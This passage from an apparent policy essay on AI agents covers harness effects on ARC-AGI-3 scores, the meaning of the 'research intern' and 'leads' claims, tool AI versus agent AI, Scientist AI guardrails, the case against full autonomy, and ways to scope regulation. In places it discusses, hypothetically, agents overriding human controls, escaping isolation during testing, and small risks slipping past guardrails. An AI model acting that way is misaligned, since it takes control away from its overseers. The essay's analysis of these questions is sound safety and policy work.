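| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model chooses which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and summarises long conversations. Astra did better with those features at no reasoning effort than without them at maximum effort.

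OpenAI had found a similar effect in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record raised Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

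OpenAI argues that tests should use these settings because it trains and deploys its models with them. ARC Prize wants a shared interface so that it can compare models from different companies. Both positions are reasonable, but scores from the two setups shouldn't be compared with each other. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

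If a company had promised extra precautions for any model that scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-3, Astra would need them on one harness but not on the other. ARC-AGI-3 isn't a safety test, though, and a test of dangerous abilities might not show the same 37-point gap.

A success in a minimal harness therefore shows that a model can do something, but a failure is only weak evidence that it can't. A company that wants to claim a model lacks a dangerous ability should test it with the best scaffold available, and test again when better ones appear, including any that outsiders build after the release. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, cleared every level when run in a harness from Nvidia.

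A test of the model alone can understate or overstate the harm the full system could do, because tools give the model more ways to do harm and a product's safeguards may block some of them.

### "Research intern" and "leads"

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully had needed a human to intervene at least once.

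Those interventions don't contradict the claim, because the definition allows for human direction. But they matter to anyone who takes "intern" to mean someone who can work alone for a day. OpenAI's next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. According to Fortune, it would be able to set its own research questions. In 2026, high-level planning was still a very small part of what OpenAI's agents wrote.

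In Anthropic's announcement that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, "leads" is also a defined term. It means AL4 on a scale that, according to Mint, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic found no area of this work at AL5.

The 90% figure changed meaning as it spread. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary wrote that Claude also collaborates with staff on about 90% of their work. Mint reported that the figure of more than 90% includes the work Claude leads, which leaves roughly 64% for collaboration.

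The percentage also depends on how one divides research into tasks. Epoch AI, which developed the scale, lists over sixty tasks and calls the list a first version. If Claude leads mostly routine tasks, it could lead 26% of the work but contribute a much smaller share of the important ideas.

Neither term is a good safety threshold. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating it fully. A company could truthfully say that no AI does its research autonomously even if AI had already made that research go much faster than people could oversee.

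### Would AI be safer without agency?

If agency causes some of the risk, developers might build powerful systems without it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested this in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). His example was Google Maps, which works out a route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A "tool AI" would similarly work out which action best served a goal and explain the result, but leave the user to take the action.

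The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools would lose out to agents. Waiting for a person to approve every suggestion slows the system down, so companies have a reason to remove that step. Agents may also become more capable, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run.

The economic prediction has held up fairly well. Companies attached tools to their chatbots, and experienced users of Claude Code often let it act without approval. ARC-AGI-3 illustrates the point about learning, since a player has to act to find out the rules. But Branwen's argument is about what people will choose to build, and laws or liability could change that choice. The argument doesn't show that a tool would be as dangerous as an agent.

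In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that a collection of AI services could provide very advanced abilities without any single agent that pursued long-term goals. One service might design a bridge and another might test the design, each with a limited task and budget, while people decided whether to build it. Drexler claimed only that people wouldn't need a powerful general agent to get these benefits, not that nobody could build one.

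But services can combine to form an agent. If a program keeps calling the design and testing services until it reaches a goal, and then orders the steel, it works like version D on a larger scale. Whether Drexler's plan is safer depends on who connects the services and where people still make the decisions.

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) revived the idea of non-agentic AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Their proposed "Scientist AI" combines a model that generates theories to explain data with a system that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Its training would reward explaining the world, not acting in it or pleasing people. Scientists could use it for research, and developers could use it as a guardrail. For example, before version D paid a $1,000 refund, the guardrail would estimate the chance that the payment was harmful and block it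 if that chance was too high.

One objection is that a few lines of code could turn the Scientist AI into an agent. The code would query the system for the action most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action, feed the result back and repeat. The system's safety would then depend on who had access to it as well as how its developers had trained it.

The guardrail has a different weakness, because it lets small risks add up. Suppose it blocks any action with more than a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm. A billion actions just below that limit would still cause about 1,000 serious harms. The guardrail would need a limit on total risk and accurate risk estimates for actions unlike any it had evaluated before.

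The proposal could still be useful despite both objections. If developers could show that a guardrail had no goals of its own, they would also have shown that it had no reason to help an agent deceive people.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to give up only fully autonomous agents, whose code can go beyond predefined constraints. Their argument is based on what people still control at each level. With a multi-step agent, people still decide which functions exist, but not which one runs or when. A fully autonomous agent can write new functions, so people lose that control too, and the agent may be able to override any control that remains.

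Mitchell and colleagues also argue that harms compound. An attacker who takes over an agent and steals confidential information can use that information to damage the user's reputation or finances, and to find further targets. They accept that autonomy has benefits, such as sparing users work, but think that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

The most obvious objection to drawing the line at writing code is that this ability is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. A coding agent in a sealed container can do very little harm whatever it writes, while an agent with one fixed payment tool can empty an account. Mitchell and colleagues could answer that the container is itself a predefined constraint, so the coding agent isn't fully autonomous. That answer preserves their argument but makes it apply to few products, because almost every product has some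 constraint. Their position then becomes that developers should never remove the last effective limit, which is easier to defend but doesn't tell developers which limits are effective.

A defender of autonomy could also say that keeping a person in control isn't always safer. A driverless car that waited for permission to brake would be more dangerous, and tired reviewers approve requests they shouldn't. These examples support automatic action in particular cases, within limits that people set beforehand, but not letting the system rewrite those limits.

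Researchers might need to build fully autonomous systems in isolation to learn how to control them. A ban on deployment would allow that research, but a ban on development would prevent it. The isolation would have to hold, which is hard to guarantee when developers are testing whether the system can escape.

### Four ways to write a rule

Someone drafting a rule can define its scope by a label, a property, a capability or a use. The table applies an example of each to the refund assistant.

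| Scope | Example | Versions it covers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "Providers of AI agents must..." | D, and C if "agent" includes pipelines | Dangerous systems under another name |
| Property | "Software that can pay money without a person's approval must..." | C and D | Harm done through a person, such as bad advice |
| Capability | "Systems whose model scores above 80% on a given test must..." | All four or none, if they share a model | Weak models with powerful tools |
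| Use | "Software that decides refund claims must..." | C and D | General-purpose agents with no stated use |

A rule based on a label is the easiest to write, but also the easiest to avoid. A property such as the power to make payments is harder to disguise, but a rule based on it can cover too much, including an ordinary standing order at a bank. A rule based on a capability threshold can give early warning about a new model before anyone has put it in a product, but Astra's scores show that the rule would also have to specify the harness.

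Rules scoped by use match the harm most closely when the use is known. The EU AI Act assigns its high-risk duties this way, but handling refunds isn't among its high-risk uses, so the strictest duties wouldn't apply to any of the four versions.

A rule can also combine two properties. It might require a log and an off switch for any software that can pay out more than $500 a day without approval, and add repeated testing if a model's output determines who gets paid or how much. Version C would need the log and the switch. Because its model's label determines who reaches the payment step, it would also need some testing, though far less than version D. Version D would still need testing if its payment tool were moved into ordinary code, because the model would still set the amount.
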